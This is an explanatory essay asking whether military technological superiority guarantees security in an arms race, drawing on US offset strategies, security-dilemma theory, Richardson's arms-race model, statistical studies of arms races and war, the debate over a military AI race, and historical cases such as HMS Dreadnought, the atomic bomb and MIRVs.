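# Does Military Technological Superiority Guarantee Security in an Arms Race?

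## What do technological superiority and security mean?

In an arms race, two or more rivals build up or improve their weapons largely in response to each other. Britain and Germany competed in battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union competed in nuclear weapons for most of the Cold War. Rivals sometimes mainly want more weapons than the other side, but often they want technological superiority, which means having weapons and supporting systems that a rival cannot yet match in quality, regardless of how many each side has.

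States usually want technological superiority in order to be safe. They expect much better weapons to deter attacks and defeat any that occur. There are two serious arguments against this expectation, one about how rivals respond and one about accidents. Both depend on what "superiority" and "security" mean.

The definition of superiority includes "supporting systems" because a weapon is rarely much use by itself. A guided missile needs satellites or aircraft to find its target, a network to relay the target's position, and people who have practised using all of it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, argues in *Defense Technology Strategy* (2020) that technology alone rarely decides a war, but that it can make battles hopelessly one-sided when combined with the right organization, training and ideas about how to fight. Its example is the Gulf War of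 1991, when American forces with stealth aircraft, satellite navigation and precision-guided weapons defeated Saddam Hussein's army at a casualty ratio of 30 to 1.

The word "having" also matters, because a state can spend a great deal on an advanced technology without gaining superiority. For fifteen years the US Navy funded work on a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electromagnetic force instead of an explosive charge. Officials and contractors called it revolutionary. But the barrels wore out quickly, the gun needed more electricity than ships could readily supply, and the Navy cancelled the program in 2021 after spending about $500 million, according to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*.

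Superiority is supposed to produce safety chiefly through deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable retaliation. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, distinguishes two methods. A state can deny the attacker any credible way to achieve its objective, or it can threaten severe punishment. Most states use both. According to the study, measures that make an attack harder or more damaging for the attacker deter it only to the extent that they change its perceptions. A weapon therefore cannot deter a rival that does not know about it or does not believe in it.

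Since 1945 many strategists have valued deterrence above victory. The American nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie wrote in 1946 that the chief purpose of the armed forces had until then been to win wars, and from then on must be to avert them. CNAS's *The Eroding Balance of Terror* (2018) opens with this remark.

Security here means a low total risk of grave harm to the state, whether from attack, its own accidents or the accidents of others. Defining it as safety from attack alone would make the question easier, but most people care about accidents too, because a nuclear explosion on home soil is a catastrophe whether an enemy or a faulty switch causes it.

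Accidents can also start wars, so the two kinds of harm overlap. During the Cold War, failures in computerized early-warning systems, which detect incoming missiles, caused numerous nuclear crises that came close to disaster, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The same study lists an accident at sea among the most likely triggers of a conflict between the United States and China. Some accidents can harm other countries without starting a war. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, warns in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses or radiation that other countries accidentally release could become as much an American problem as a foreign one.

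An invented example shows why the total risk matters. Suppose that each year a state faces a 2 percent chance of a grave attack, a 0.5 percent chance of a grave accident with its own weapons, and a 0.5 percent chance of grave harm from another state's accident. The total is about 3 percent. The state then fields new weapons that halve the chance of attack to 1 percent. If these weapons are harder to control and rivals soon build their own, each accident risk might double to 1 percent, which would bring the total back to about 3 percent. The state would be superior and its deterrent would work, but it would be no more secure than before. If the accident risks rose less, it would be more secure. Nobody has the real figures, and Danzig contends that nobody can reliably estimate them.

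### Why the United States made superiority its policy

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* quotes the strategist Thomas Mahnken's view that no nation in recent history has emphasized technology in planning and waging war more than the United States. The policy began as a way to save money and manpower. By 1947 the United States had cut its wartime armed forces by about 85 percent, but the Soviet Union had not done the same. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021) puts Soviet conventional ground forces at nearly three times those of the United States and the key allies defending Western Europe. President Eisenhower believed that tripling the American contingent would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not pay for much more themselves.

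So his administration relied on nuclear weapons, in which the United States was well ahead. If Soviet armies invaded Western Europe, it would inflict "massive retaliatory damage" with both long-range weapons and smaller battlefield ones. This was mostly deterrence by punishment. Pentagon officials later called the approach an "offset", because it used an advantage in one area to make up for a disadvantage in another.

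The threat lost force as the Soviet arsenal grew, because it was hard to believe that a president would order a nuclear strike over a limited attack when he knew the Soviets would fire their own missiles in return. By the mid-1970s American planners wanted a way to stop an invasion without nuclear weapons. The Arab-Israeli war of 1973, in which armored units took losses of up to 50 percent, had shown them what a tank war in Europe might look like. They turned to new technologies: stealth aircraft, self-guided bombs and missiles, better sensors, and networks to connect them. They planned to strike behind the front line and destroy the second wave of Soviet forces before it could join the battle, which is deterrence by denial. Harold Brown, then Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1981 that superior technology could balance an adversary's numbers without matching him "tank-for-tank or soldier-for-soldier".

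Andrew Marshall, one of the officials behind the policy, also thought that trying to match American weapons might strain the Soviet economy and force the Kremlin into uncomfortable choices. On this view, the policy was partly meant to make a rival try to catch up, so a rival's catching up does not always show that the policy has failed.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* lists several other attractions that had little to do with the Soviet Union: long-range weapons keep American soldiers out of danger, accurate ones kill fewer civilians, and a state confident that its strikes will succeed makes more believable threats.

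The most recent offset dates from 2014, and its main advocate was Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense. By then, China and Russia had built long-range missiles and air defenses that could make it much harder for American forces to fight in Asia or Europe. *Work Calls for Third Offset Strategy to Bolster Future of Warfighting* (Cronk, 2015) reports his warning that the American "margin of technological superiority" was eroding, particularly in guided munitions. Work's remedy was robotics and AI. In *Reagan Defense Forum* (2015), a public conversation published by the Pentagon, he described machines that would respond to cyberattacks and hypersonic missiles faster than any person could, software that would help commanders decide, and uncrewed vehicles that would fight beside crewed ones. He thought it would be shameful if, ten years later, the first one through a breach was not a robot.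 He said the purpose was to make war with another great power very unlikely.

The nuclear weapons of the 1950s and the precision weapons of the 1970s and 1980s can fairly be described as ways of making up for a rival's larger numbers. People often describe the third offset, the AI program, the same way, but the description fits it less well. Gentile and colleagues describe its aim as addressing the particular difficulties of fighting China and Russia, and explicitly not as offsetting their numbers. Work was less strict about this distinction, and spoke in 2015 of adversaries "who might outnumber you". *The Next Offset*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, returns to the older idea and calls for an offset against China because of its advantages in mass and scale.

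The series of three offsets was also partly constructed later. Nobody in Eisenhower's administration spoke of an offset, and Work's circle told the story of past successes to win support inside the Pentagon. How successful those programs were is uncertain. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never invaded Western Europe, so, as Gentile and colleagues point out, nobody can say whether better weapons would have beaten it back. The quick victory over Iraq in 1991 is evidence that the weapons worked, but against a much weaker opponent. American technology may have deterred the Soviet leaders from invading, or they may never have intended to invade.

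### Two arguments against relying on a lead

One argument is that when a state falls behind, it has a strong reason to copy or counter the leader's weapons, and eventually it usually does. Each side then has more destructive weapons than before, neither has an advantage, and a war between them would be worse. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to become safer make another less safe, so the other responds.

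Danzig makes the other argument that "superiority is not synonymous with security", and his would apply even to a state whose rivals never attacked. Deterrence works by discouraging people who intend harm, so it does not prevent accidents, which nobody intends. The technologies that give a state its lead tend to be new, complex and opaque, so even their operators often cannot tell why they behave as they do, and Danzig expects them to cause accidents. He also expects rivals to acquire them soon after the leading state does, often with lower safety standards.

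These arguments overlap, since Danzig also relies on rivals catching up. But either could hold without the other. Rivals might copy a weapon that never malfunctions, and a country might have an accident with a weapon that only it can build.

### Three questions in one

Whether superiority brings security involves three questions that need separate answers: whether a lead lasts, whether it prevents attack while it lasts, and how it affects the risk of accidents.

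Military superiority could be useful even if every lead in history has been short. A ten-year lead could be well worth having if those are the years in which a rival is most tempted to attack. When asked about AI in 2015, Work said that he foresaw only a temporary advantage, not an enduring 40-year one, and that he was content as long as others were the ones doing the chasing.

A large lead also does not ensure that a state will avoid attack. In the 39-day war that began on February 28, 2026, American forces carried out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran. Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region, and seven American service members died. In June, Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) judged that the United States had not achieved its objectives, despite being far more powerful than Iran by every metric. The case is limited evidence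 about deterrence, because Iran was retaliating in a war already under way rather than starting one against a stronger state. But it shows that a state can keep its superiority throughout a war and still take damage.

Assessing the risk of accidents requires another kind of evidence, such as how often warning systems raise false alarms or guided missiles go off course. These rates cannot be inferred from the number of wars that a technological lead has prevented, even if someone could count them. A state could keep its lead, deter every rival, and still lose a city to an accident with its own weapons.

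Finally, a single clear case of a superior state coming to grave harm is enough to refute the claim that superiority guarantees security, but it does not settle whether superiority helps on the whole. Danzig himself still calls superiority the primary goal for the United States, though he wants more work on its side effects. A state that stopped competing might face a rival with better weapons, and that rival's accidents could still harm it. Judging whether superiority helps therefore requires comparing the total risk a state runs with a lead to the total risk it would run at parity or behind.

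## Why can every side arm and none become safer?

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. He argued that, with no world government to protect it, a state that fears attack acquires more power to protect itself. Its neighbors do not know what it will do with that power, so they prepare for the worst. The first state then has more to fear than before, and the cycle repeats, even if nobody involved wants a war.

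Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts arming with the ways people protect themselves in ordinary life. People who put bars on their windows or avoid dark streets become safer, and only criminals have reason to mind. States have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Before 1914 Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid foreign coasts, cut off foreign trade and isolate foreign colonies. Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, told the King that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis considers the British position half right, because Germany did build its fleet against Britain, but German colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British fleet.

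### The arms race as a game

Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Each state ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking listed first below.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A does better by arming, because it gains a lead (4 instead of 3). If B arms, A still does better by arming, because it avoids falling behind (2 instead of 1). B reasons the same way. So both arm and get 2, although they could both have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

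Real officials have ranked outcomes in much this way. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain a considerable offensive advantage. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. The memorandum favored building, since wasting money was much better than letting Russia build alone. It left out the possibility that neither side would build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis.

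The table assumes that each state would rather have a lead than mutual restraint. A state that only wants to be safe might prefer mutual restraint, which is cheaper and carries less risk of war. Its ranking then matches what Jervis calls the Stag Hunt, after a story by Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them may run off after a rabbit. Swapping the 3s and the 4s in the table makes mutual restraint each state's first choice, and a state then arms only if it fears that the other will.

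This difference matters for a policy of technological superiority. If a state would accept parity as long as it could trust its rival, the two can escape the arms race. If it wants a lead whatever the rival does, they can't escape in a single round of the game. But rivals who expect to deal with each other indefinitely can make their own restraint depend on the other's, which makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma.

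How much trust a state needs depends on what it would lose by being wrong. If we treat the Stag Hunt rankings as real values and *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one half. But if being caught unarmed would be a disaster, worth −7 instead of 1, holding back is better only if *p* is above 90 percent. Few governments have ever been that sure of a rival. Even if they were, Jervis notes, no government can bind its successors, so a rival that is content today may not stay content.

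Jervis thinks the fear of being cheated drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see. This was one issue when American officials debated whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive even if the Soviet Union got ahead. Supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain.

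Jervis argues that superiority does not solve the problem, even for a state far ahead of everyone else. A state that becomes invulnerable by being stronger than others also has a secure base from which to exploit them, so they have more reason to arm. He thinks a state is in the best position when it would not suffer much if others cheated, but would still lose a great deal if cooperation broke down altogether.

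### When arming is the right answer

The discussion so far has covered rivals that might settle for mutual restraint, but some won't. Nazi Germany wanted conquest, and its neighbors would not have been safer with fewer weapons. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has argued that states that only want security can usually find ways to show it. If he is right, a rival that keeps arming and makes no effort to reassure anyone is probably dangerous, and arming against it is sensible.

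Charles Glaser, another political scientist, questions whether making a rival less secure is bad in itself. Scharre (2021) explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that a less secure rival may be easier to deter, and that the harm comes only if its response leaves the first state no better off, or worse off. Glaser thinks arming can be the best policy even when the rival will respond, for instance if attacking is easier than defending, a declining state faces a rising one, or a new technology is about to make the leader's existing weapons obsolete. In that last case, the leader loses its advantage whether or not it builds the new weapon, so it gains little by holding back.

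A government has to choose a policy before it knows whether its rival is frightened or aggressive. Arming against a frightened state makes it more hostile, while restraint toward an aggressive one invites attack. A rival's military build-up is poor evidence of its motives, because both kinds of state arm.

### When does one state's safety threaten another?

Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether offense has the advantage over defense and whether other states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

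Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. This depends partly on cost. Suppose that $1 of defense offsets $3 of offense. If one state spends an extra $30 billion on weapons that could attack its neighbor, the neighbor can restore its safety by spending $10 billion on defense. If the first state reacts, it needs to spend even less, and the race dies out. If it takes $3 of defense to offset $1 of offense, the neighbor needs to spend $90 billion, and each round is bigger than the last.

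The other part is whether striking first gives an advantage. Before 1914 most European leaders thought that it did, because Bismarck's wars had been short, cheap and decisive. According to Jervis, they reacted sharply to each other's defense budgets, and in the final crisis both sides believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilization. The navies were calmer because everyone knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns would stop a fleet from attacking the enemy's ports, so at the start of the war each navy prepared to defend itself. On land, trenches and machine guns soon gave the defenders an overwhelming advantage, which showed that the dilemma had been at its worst because of a false belief about technology.

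Jervis's other condition matters because a state that can buy purely defensive weapons, and show that they are purely defensive, can become safer without alarming anyone. Fortifications come close to meeting this condition, but most of the technologies that have given the United States its lead do not. The American plan of the 1970s to destroy the second wave of a Soviet invasion was defensive in purpose, but it required weapons that could hit targets far behind the front. Soviet planners could not tell from these weapons whether they would be used only after an invasion. Software is even harder to judge because satellites cannot photograph it.

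The dilemma is worst when offense has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. It almost disappears when defense has the advantage and states can tell them apart. Critics object that nearly every weapon can serve both purposes, since an attacking army also needs air defenses. Glaser responds by comparing how easy conquest would be if both sides had a given weapon with how easy it would be if neither did. This is a better test, but it is hard to apply to a technology that has not yet been used in war.

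When neither side can protect itself from nuclear retaliation, neither gains by attacking, so Jervis treats this situation as similar to a world in which defense has the advantage. Nuclear weapons still fit the scheme awkwardly, because there is no good defense against them, so offense seems to have the advantage.

### Richardson's model

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations. Let *x* and *y* be the levels of arms of two states. Then:

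dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients *a* and *b* measure fatigue, or how much the cost of a state's existing arms discourages it from adding more. The constants *g* and *h* stand for everything else that makes a state want arms, such as old grievances, ambition or lobbying by its armed forces.

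Suppose that *k* and *l* are 0.8, *a* and *b* are 1, and *g* and *h* are 10. The race settles when neither level is changing, so *x* = 0.8*y* + 10 and *y* = 0.8*x* + 10. Since the two states are identical, *x* equals *y*, which gives 0.2*x* = 10, and both settle at 50. If neither had reacted to the other, both would have settled at 10. Reacting to each other leaves each state with five times the arms, but the gap between them is zero in both cases.

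Now suppose the first state decides to get ahead, and its *g* rises from 10 to 15. If its rival did nothing, the first state would go from 50 to 55 and lead by 5. But the rival responds by going to 54. The first state then goes to 58.2, the rival to about 56.6, and so on in smaller and smaller steps, until they reach about 63.9 and 61.1. The increase of 5 in *g* has produced a lead of 2.8 and raised the total from 100 to 125.

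Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why this happens. When the two states have the same reaction and fatigue coefficients, the final lead is (*g* − *h*)/(*a* + *k*), here 5/1.8, or about 2.8, and the final total is (*g* + *h*)/(*a* − *k*), here 25/0.2, or 125. A stronger reaction makes the lead smaller and the total larger. If *k* were 0.9, the same push would raise the total from 200 to 250, for a lead of about 2.6. If reaction outweighs fatigue (*kl* greater than *ab*), both levels grow without limit.

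The lead also arrives much sooner than most of the increase in the total. In the original example, after one unit of time the first state has about 83 percent of its final lead, but the total has risen by only 4.5 of the eventual 25. A government that judged its policy this early would think it could gain a large lead with only a small increase in the total.

Jervis's point about cost fits this model. If defense is cheaper than offense, each state can answer the other's increase with a smaller one, and arms levels settle. He also thinks Richardson's theory fits the years before 1914, when states believed that offense had the advantage and reacted strongly to each other.

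But the model measures arms, not safety. Two states at 50 might be less safe than two states at 10 because a war between them would be worse, or safer because neither could hope to win, and the equations don't determine which. Richardson's rivals also react continuously, whereas real ones can take years to copy or counter a new weapon, and the leader may be much further ahead in the meantime. A lead in quality may also matter more than a small numerical gap suggests. Being the only side with radar might be decisive, for example, even though a lead of 2.8 in battleships probably isn't.

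### Can military power rise while security falls?

The best-known claim that an arms race has made both sides less safe comes from Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York, who had been chief scientist at the Pentagon. Wiesner and York (1964) argued in *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* that American military power had increased steadily since shortly after the Second World War, while American security had "rapidly and inexorably" diminished.

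Wiesner and York's evidence was the number of Americans that a Soviet attack could kill. In the early 1950s, bombers with fission bombs could have caused millions of casualties. By the late 1950s, better bombers with thermonuclear bombs could have caused tens of millions. By 1964, with intercontinental missiles as well, the number could have been around 100 million. The Soviet Union's position was similar but worse. Wiesner and York concluded that the dilemma had "no technical solution", and that looking for one would only make things worse. They wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, followed by disarmament.

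Wiesner and York supported this with the history of two American defensive systems. SAGE was a network of radars, computers and interceptors designed in the early 1950s to stop a bomber attack. By the time it could have been ready, the Soviet Union also had missiles, which could have destroyed the system's few vital centers and let the bombers through. Nike-Zeus was supposed to shoot down incoming missile warheads one at a time. Before it was deployed, designers of offensive missiles responded by inventing decoys and rockets with several warheads, which could overwhelm it. Even a defense that stopped 90 percent of the warheads would have failed, since the rest would have been enough to destroy the cities. Wiesner and York thought defense was bound to start behind, because its designers had to learn what the offense could do before they could begin.

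This is strong evidence that better technology could not protect American cities, but weaker evidence that American weapons had made Americans less safe. Wiesner and York attribute the rising toll to the Soviet Union's use of modern science and technology. If the Soviet Union would have built those missiles anyway, American restraint would not have kept the toll down. Blaming the arms race requires showing that each side was building weapons largely because the other was.

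The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in a 1974 article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, that the record was more complicated than the standard theory, in which each side arms in reaction to the other. He calculated that American spending on strategic forces, in 1974 dollars, had exceeded $19 billion in each of three peak years between 1956 and 1961 and had fallen to $6.77 billion by 1974. The total explosive power of the American stockpile had peaked at two and a half times its 1972 level. Soviet spending rose throughout this period, so by that theory American spending should have risen too.

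Wohlstetter also attacked the common explanation that American officials exaggerated the Soviet threat and then overreacted to it. He compared 51 official predictions of Soviet deployments with what the Soviet Union later built. In 49 cases the actual number was above the middle of the predicted range, and in 42 it was above the top. Expecting a Soviet build-up did not always lead to an American one. Robert McNamara, the Defense Secretary for most of the 1960s, cited the growth of Soviet missile forces as his reason for not building a large missile defense for American cities.

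The figures rule out a simple race in which both sides keep spending more, but not every kind of reaction. The American decline began from a very high peak, and the number of American offensive warheads rose by about half between 1958–60 and 1972, even as their average size fell. A leader that slows down while its rival catches up can still be in a competition that its own earlier build-up helped to start. Richardson's model also allows arms levels to fall if one state's grievances fade or its fatigue grows.

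Wohlstetter went further and claimed that the new technology had made the United States safer. Missiles on submarines and in hardened silos were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack than the bombers of the 1950s, which sat at a few poorly protected bases, so commanders had less need to respond instantly to a warning that might be false. New devices prevented local crews from arming weapons without a release from a distant command center. He also cited the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who had argued in 1958 that competition in quality is less dangerous than competition in quantity because it lets states redirect their military budgets instead of increasing them.

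Wiesner and York were counting the deaths a war would cause, while Wohlstetter was mostly describing what made war less likely, so both could be right. If the likely death toll of a war rose from 5 million to 100 million, expected deaths per year would still fall as long as war became less than one-twentieth as likely. Nobody knows whether it did, but the example shows why more destructive weapons do not necessarily reduce security, and why a successful deterrent can leave a country exposed to a much worse disaster than before.

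### Do arms races lead to war?

One way to test the theory is to check whether disputes between states more often become wars when the states have been racing. In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. He estimated how fast each side's military spending had been growing before the dispute and multiplied the two rates. A high result was supposed to mean that both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

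A gap of 82 percent against 4 percent is extraordinary in the study of war, and other scholars soon found problems with Wallace's method. He multiplied the two states' growth rates, which can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. If one state's spending grows by 20 percent a year and its rival's by 2 percent, the pair scores 40, more than the 36 scored by two rivals that each grow by 6 percent. Wallace also split the world wars into many separate pairs of countries, and these pairs made up most of the evidence for his theory. One large war could therefore count as many confirmations, even though its outbreaks were closely connected.

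In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Diehl (1983) recoded the data for 1816 to 1970 and found almost no link between mutual military build-ups and war. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent of the wars did not follow one. One of his tabulations, with slightly different counts, shows 3 wars in 13 disputes after a build-up and 9 in 73 without one. With so few cases, a gap that large would occur by chance about 30 percent of the time.

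In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle whether disputes are more likely to become wars after an arms race. She tested several combinations of arms-race measures and dispute lists, and found a positive and statistically significant link with every combination. Excluding the controversial pairs of states from the world wars made little difference. In one test, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars, compared with 17 of 204 other disputes. The link was much weaker than Wallace had reported.

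All of these studies begin with disputes, so they miss any arms race that frightened two rivals into avoiding disputes altogether. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison addressed this by looking for arms races between long-standing rivals whether or not a dispute followed. They found that racing made both disputes and wars more likely, the opposite of what deterrence should produce. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between such rivals show a gap similar to Sample's, although their measure of military build-ups is still provisional.

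| Data | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Excluding Wallace's results, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not become wars. Many wars also began without an arms race, including 17 of the 31 in Sample's test. So an arms race is neither necessary nor sufficient for war. But none of these studies found that disputes were less likely to become wars after an arms race, as one would expect if "peace through strength" usually worked for both sides at once.

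It is harder to tell whether arms races *cause* any of these wars. States arm when they expect a war, so races and wars could go together even if weapons had no effect. Suppose there are 100 pairs of rivals. Whether or not they arm, twenty pairs with a bitter quarrel have a 40 percent chance of war, and the other eighty have a 5 percent chance. Fifteen of the bitter pairs expect a war and arm, as do ten of the others. The 25 pairs that arm would have 6.5 wars on average, a rate of 26 percent. The 75 that don't would have 5.5, or about 7 percent. These percentages are almost the same as Sample's, even though arming caused none of the wars in this example.

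Studying only rivals helps because all of them are hostile to some degree, but some rivalries are far more dangerous than others. In *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) responded to Sample by calling for tests that could show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious. The figures in the table cannot show this. Wallace was fairly cautious, concluding that an arms race is, at the very least, an early warning that a dispute may escalate. That can be true even if disarming would not have prevented the war.

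The data have other limits. *The Outcomes of Military Buildups* (Sample, 2002) points out that virtually all of the earlier research concerned major powers, which may not behave like smaller ones. More important here, these studies examine whether two states were building up their forces, not whether one had better weapons. They are therefore evidence about the competition that a search for superiority can set off, but they provide little evidence about a state that already has a large lead. Such a state's rival may be tempted to attack before falling further behind, or may be too weak to attack at all.

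### Is military AI an arms race?

Politicians and journalists often speak of an AI arms race between the United States and China. Scharre, a defense analyst at CNAS, rejected the phrase in 2021 for two reasons. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and most of the investment in it is private and unrelated to weapons. The second is that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. Under Wallace's definition, an arms race requires both rivals' military spending to grow abnormally fast, by more than 10 percent a year and sometimes by as much as 20 to 25 percent, compared with a normal 4 or 5 percent. An outside estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

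That figure is too old to describe 2025 or 2026, when spending was almost certainly higher. But a bigger AI budget would not by itself meet Wallace's test, which concerns total military spending. A $700 billion budget that grows by 5 percent gains $35 billion in a year. For AI alone to raise that growth to 10 percent, military AI spending would have to rise by another $35 billion that year, seven times the entire 2020 estimate. The rival's budget would also have to be growing abnormally. Unless both have happened, Scharre's conclusion still holds on the definition he used.

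Other scholars, however, define an arms race without a spending threshold. If rivals need only arm largely in response to each other, military AI can qualify even while spending on it is low, since Robert Work's case for the American program rested on Chinese and Russian advances. Spending is also a poor measure of software, because a military that adapts a commercial model benefits from research that never appears in a defense budget. Nor can a country count its rival's AI systems as easily as its ships.

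Scharre disagrees with people who talk of a race in military AI, but he does think it creates a security dilemma. States can end up worse off, even without spending much, if the competition changes war itself. His example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly out of fear of what France was doing, and it caused more suffering on both sides without giving either a great advantage.

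With AI, Scharre worries most about speed. In 2016 Robert Work asked what the United States should do if its rivals let machines make decisions, and the machines decided faster than American officers could, even if they decided badly. Each side might then hand over more decisions to keep up. Neither would gain a lasting advantage, and both would have less control over how a war escalated or ended. Scharre sees the same pattern in financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to "flash crashes", price collapses too fast for people to stop. Regulators responded by requiring exchanges to halt trading automatically when prices move too quickly. States at war have no regulator, so they would have to agree on any such limits among themselves.

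## How long does a technological lead last?

The time that a rival needs to catch up, which Richardson's model leaves out, has ranged from a few years to a few decades.

| Technology | First to have it | Rival | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship, in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | just under 3 years |
| Atomic bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
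| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Missiles with several separately aimed warheads, on land | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1974 or 1975 | 4 or 5 years |
| The same, on submarines | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1977 | 7 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | United States, 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |

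When a rival builds its first bomb or ship, the leader may already have hundreds, so most of these gaps understate how long the leader stayed ahead.

### Battleships and nuclear bombs

Most battleships before 1906 had four heavy guns. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the British fleet in December 1906, had ten, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. It made all older battleships obsolete, and Britain had more of those than any other country. Germany had little hope of matching the fleet Britain had built over decades, but now it only had to match the new ships. When war began in August 1914, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (a faster type with thinner armor), and Germany had 17.

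Britain's lead in older battleships was going to lose its value whether or not it built HMS Dreadnought. The US Congress had authorized two ships of the same kind in March 1905, before Britain began building, and Japan was planning one as well. This is one of the situations in which Charles Glaser thinks a leader gains little by holding back. Building first at least gave Britain a head start. Germany also had to widen the Kiel Canal, its shortcut between the Baltic and the North Sea, because the new battleships were too big for it, and it finished the work only in the summer of 1914.

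The American atomic monopoly ended sooner than Washington expected. Three weeks after the first Soviet test, a CIA estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The length of the American lead in hydrogen bombs depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. In November 1952 the United States tested a device with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, but it was as big as a small building, and no aircraft could have carried it. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a far weaker bomb that got part of its energy from fusion and that a bomber could carry. The Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage bomb, which can be made almost arbitrarily powerful, until 1955. By then the United States had tested two-stage bombs that aircraft could deliver.

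The United States also had many more bombs and bombers. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, it kept a large advantage in deliverable nuclear weapons for much of the 1950s, well after its monopoly had ended.

### Missiles with several warheads

A missile with MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States began testing them in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. They were a cheap way to add firepower without building more missiles, and they could overwhelm any Soviet missile defense.

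*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) uses American archives to show how much President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, expected from this lead. The 1972 SALT I agreement let the Soviet Union have more long-range missiles than the United States, 2,347 to 1,710. But MIRVs gave the United States more warheads, about 5,900 to 3,700 by the White House's count. Kissinger told senators that this lead in warheads would last for the five years of the agreement even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs too.

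Soviet deployment of MIRVs began in 1974, according to Kieninger, and the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. In Krepon and Wheeler's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, the Russian analysts Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin date the first Soviet land-based MIRVs to 1975, on missiles that carried six or eight warheads each. The first American land-based missiles with MIRVs had carried three each.

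Even if Kissinger was right about the total number of warheads, the total mattered less than what the Soviet warheads could hit. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and it takes two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. If each missile has one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys about 500 missiles and has none left, while its victim still has 500. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can aim two at every silo by firing only 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. According to the Department of Defense's official history, the real danger was that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles with MIRVs and heavy payloads could have destroyed the most accurate American land-based missiles in a surprise attack.

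MIRVs also made each missile a more valuable target, since destroying one could eliminate ten warheads, and this gave both sides more reason to fire first in a crisis. American submarines were still safe at sea, so the United States could have retaliated even after losing its silos. But within a decade, the technology that was supposed to restore American superiority had made part of the American arsenal vulnerable.

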